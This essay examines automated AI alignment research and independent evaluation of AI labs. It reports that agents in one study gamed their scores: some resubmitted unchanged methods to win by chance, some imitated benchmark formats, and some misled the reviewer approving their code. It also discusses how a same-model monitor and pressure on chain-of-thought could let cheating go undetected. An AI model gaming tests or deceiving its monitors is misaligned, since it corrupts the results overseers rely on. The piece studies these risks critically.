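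where the baseline is the untrained model's score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which punishes uneven progress. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a single zero brings the whole score to zero. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

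The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for giving in to users' beliefs) and 96% (for reward hacking). The paper reports 82% for deception, though Anthropic's summary gives 85%.

Chen and colleagues consider this task comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, instead of a fallible human, measures whether a fix works. But only some of their benchmarks compare the model's output with a fixed rule. In others, a language model grades free-form answers, so the leaderboard reflects any biases in that grading.

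The study does guard well against narrow gaming. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and for each failure the researchers held back one benchmark that the agents didn't know existed. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered.

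The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to pick which of the leading methods to test further, so it could no longer serve as a held-out test of that choice. For the final test they used Petri, a tool in which language models play the users in long adversarial conversations and grade the tested model's behavior. They had not used Petri's scores to select anything. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every type of failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

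In a later part of the study, Petri's score was itself the target, which removed that protection. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

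This is an impressive result for so little data, but the researchers used the same score to choose the winner and to show that it works. Some of the 65% may come from luck, since the winner was the best of more than 50 attempts, and some from habits that Petri's judge scores highly. The researchers blocked two obvious shortcuts by rejecting solutions that made the model more likely to notice a test or to refuse harmless requests. Another audit, not used in the search, would show how much of the gain remains.

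Luck also affects the comparison with people. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people never saw a score for their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and saw the score of each. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 60% of the gap, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of three points. The highest score will typically be about 68%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this upward bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

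Some agents worked out the same statistics and used them to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. Some attempts did more than one of these. None of the 39 were included in the reported results.

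The monitor that approved the code and the reviewer that confirmed the flagged cases were both Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. The 2.4% rate therefore includes only what Opus 4.8 identified as cheating. If the model does not classify a questionable shortcut as cheating, it might take the shortcut as a researcher and approve it as a monitor. The researchers add that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder to raise its score might tamper with the scoring or pick its runs selectively.

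### Keeping one signal out of training

The cheating agents often revealed what they were doing in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. One described re-running its method as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Such reasoning is useful evidence as long as the model has no incentive to make it look good. OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from the automated graders it uses in training, which avoids rewarding the model for making its reasoning look good.

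If a grader could read a model's reasoning and deducted marks for every plan to cheat, the model could avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating without writing down the plan. If cheating earned more reward, training would favour cheating without a written plan, and the developer would lose the warning that written plans had provided. A grader that sees only the final output does not reward innocent-looking reasoning.

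Hiding the reasoning removes only the direct pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on answers may also change how the model reasons. Hiding the reasoning also does not guarantee that a model writes down what drives its behaviour. Developers could bring the pressure back without noticing if they keep discarding training runs until one passes the monitor that reads the reasoning, because this selects for models whose reasoning looks harmless.

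Chen and colleagues propose training automated researchers on tests of how well their reasoning reveals what they are doing. This could make cheating easier to catch, but it would also make the chain of thought a training target, and scores could rise because the models had learned what the tests measure. A developer who tried it would need a separate test of openness that was not used in training, just as the Opus 4.8 experiment needed an audit other than Petri.

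### Systems that write and review their own papers

People chose the benchmarks in the alignment study, but other systems also come up with the question, write the paper and review it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* that completing all these steps does not make the output science. They define *workflow closure* as a system's ability to go from idea to evaluated paper without human involvement, using evaluation signals from inside the system. *Scientific closure* requires that the results are judged against several objectives that can't be reduced to one number, that someone functionally different from the producer validates them, and that researchers in the field can contest and reuse them.

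They describe three "collapses", in which a system replaces one of these requirements with an internal substitute, and they checked 21 systems for each:

| Collapse | Internal substitute | Strong cases, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A single number decides which changes to keep | 17 |
| Validation | Self-review, related models or benchmark feedback | 15 |
| Acceptance | The process ends with a score, report or paper | 19 |

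Twelve systems had a strong collapse in all three, and no system fully avoided any of them. Wang and colleagues think each collapse encourages the next. A single number is easy to check internally, and once an internal check seems sufficient, there is little reason to show the work to anyone else. If the process ends with a score, the system has a strong incentive to work toward it.

They don't think automation makes this inevitable, because some systems outside the 21 require an external step before a result counts. In Robin, which searches for new medicines, a candidate molecule counts as validated only after laboratory tests. CRISPR-GPT needs an expert's approval at critical points. In one mathematical project, a proof had to pass the Lean checker, and mathematicians supervised the work as it progressed.

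The distinction is useful, but the validation category is too broad because it groups benchmark feedback with self-review. HGM, a system that improves itself using a benchmark of real software problems called SWE-bench, gets the same label as CycleResearcher, which pairs a language model that writes papers with another that supplies its reward. SWE-bench runs tests on the code, so it can expose errors in HGM's work regardless of how HGM's own models rate it. CycleResearcher's reward has no comparable outside source. A benchmark covers only a small part of what makes good science, but it can be a reference signal, so the figure of 15 overstates how many of these loops are closed in the sense of having no outside signal to correct errors.

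Wang and colleagues also argue that an external checker is not enough unless its output decides whether the loop continues. This is true if the aim is for the system to learn from its mistakes. But readers can still use a later check to decide which papers to believe, which is the main question for many of them. The audit can't answer that question because it classifies how the systems work and doesn't measure how often their papers are wrong.

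Outside reviewers have assessed the work of one of the 21 systems, The AI Scientist from the company Sakana AI. Its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a major AI conference. Those reviews are independent evidence, but workshop reviewers mostly see the finished manuscript, so a paper can pass if its written argument looks sound.

A stricter test would be to have agents take up a question that a team of researchers had studied but not yet published on, and then have that team assess the agents' paper. The team would be better placed than a general reviewer to see that an experiment doesn't answer the question. Workflow closure, by contrast, requires only that the system run its experiments and evaluate its own paper. Because the team's members might be attached to their own approach, they would need to support a rejection with reasons that other researchers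 could check.

### Who checks the laboratories

Unlike outside researchers, who have no particular reason to want an agent to succeed, an AI company has an interest in how its models score. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that developers cannot credibly evaluate their own products, however sophisticated their methods, for the same reason that companies cannot audit their own accounts and drug companies cannot approve their own drugs. The argument holds even if a company reports nothing false, because it could run ten sound evaluations and publish only the most flattering one, and outsiders couldn't tell that it had made a selection.

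Drug companies run many of the trials of their own drugs, and regulators then examine the data and decide on approval. The comparison with medicine therefore supports independent review of test results, but not necessarily independent testing. Developers may be the best people to run many of the tests, as long as someone else can see all the results and reach a different verdict. Goldfarb and colleagues have an interest in the argument because their company offers the kind of outside evaluation they recommend.

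METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an outside reviewer can judge a lab's work differently from the lab itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its size, framing and coarse questions, and because METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, repeated both objections.

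METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a disagreement in November over Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR published a longer assessment on the same day, after an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration and, as of October 2026, attributed most of it to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.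 One person's output can rise much faster than a whole company's progress, so the staff's estimate is not a good measure of overall progress.

Another threshold in Anthropic's policy is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. An estimate of 1.9 with such a wide interval can't settle the matter by itself, and the policy also counts acceleration that the company expects but hasn't yet observed. Interpreting the evidence therefore requires judgment, and Anthropic's own judgment would have consequences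 for the company.

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that outsiders know less, and METR's experience partly supports them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a company can share a lot with outsiders, but it chooses what to share. The 1.9 figure relies on Anthropic's own version of a capability index, and METR got the benchmark scores for unreleased models from Anthropic. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewers could do so through the data it gives them.

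The public sees less than the reviewers did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, though METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but the public is left trusting METR where it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research in *When AI Builds AI* as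 almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

An evaluator may also hesitate to criticise a developer whose fees it depends on. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company could withdraw both from an evaluator it disliked. METR has published criticisms, so this possibility has probably not silenced it, but an evaluator with no other source of data would be more vulnerable to this pressure.

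Formal independence also does not remove shared errors. If an outside firm uses Claude to judge Claude's work, Anthropic cannot alter the verdict, but the judge may have the same blind spots as the generator. An Anthropic employee who checks the work by hand has different blind spots, but works for a company with a stake in the result. Using judges from several companies helps less than it appears to, for the reasons Kim and colleagues found. An outside evaluator therefore needs true labels to check its own AI judges as much as a developer does.

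In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged to match this commitment at OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*, September 2026). Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to its employees' access (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics (Raj, *AI is now building AI*).

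McCandlish wrote that METR's November assessment had begun well before that pledge and was separate from the embedded evaluators, though he cited it as a good example of why such evaluators are worth having. He also promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. Giving evaluators access like an employee's would answer much of the complaint that outsiders know too little. Whether the public learns more will depend on whether embedded evaluators can publish evidence that the company would prefer to redact.
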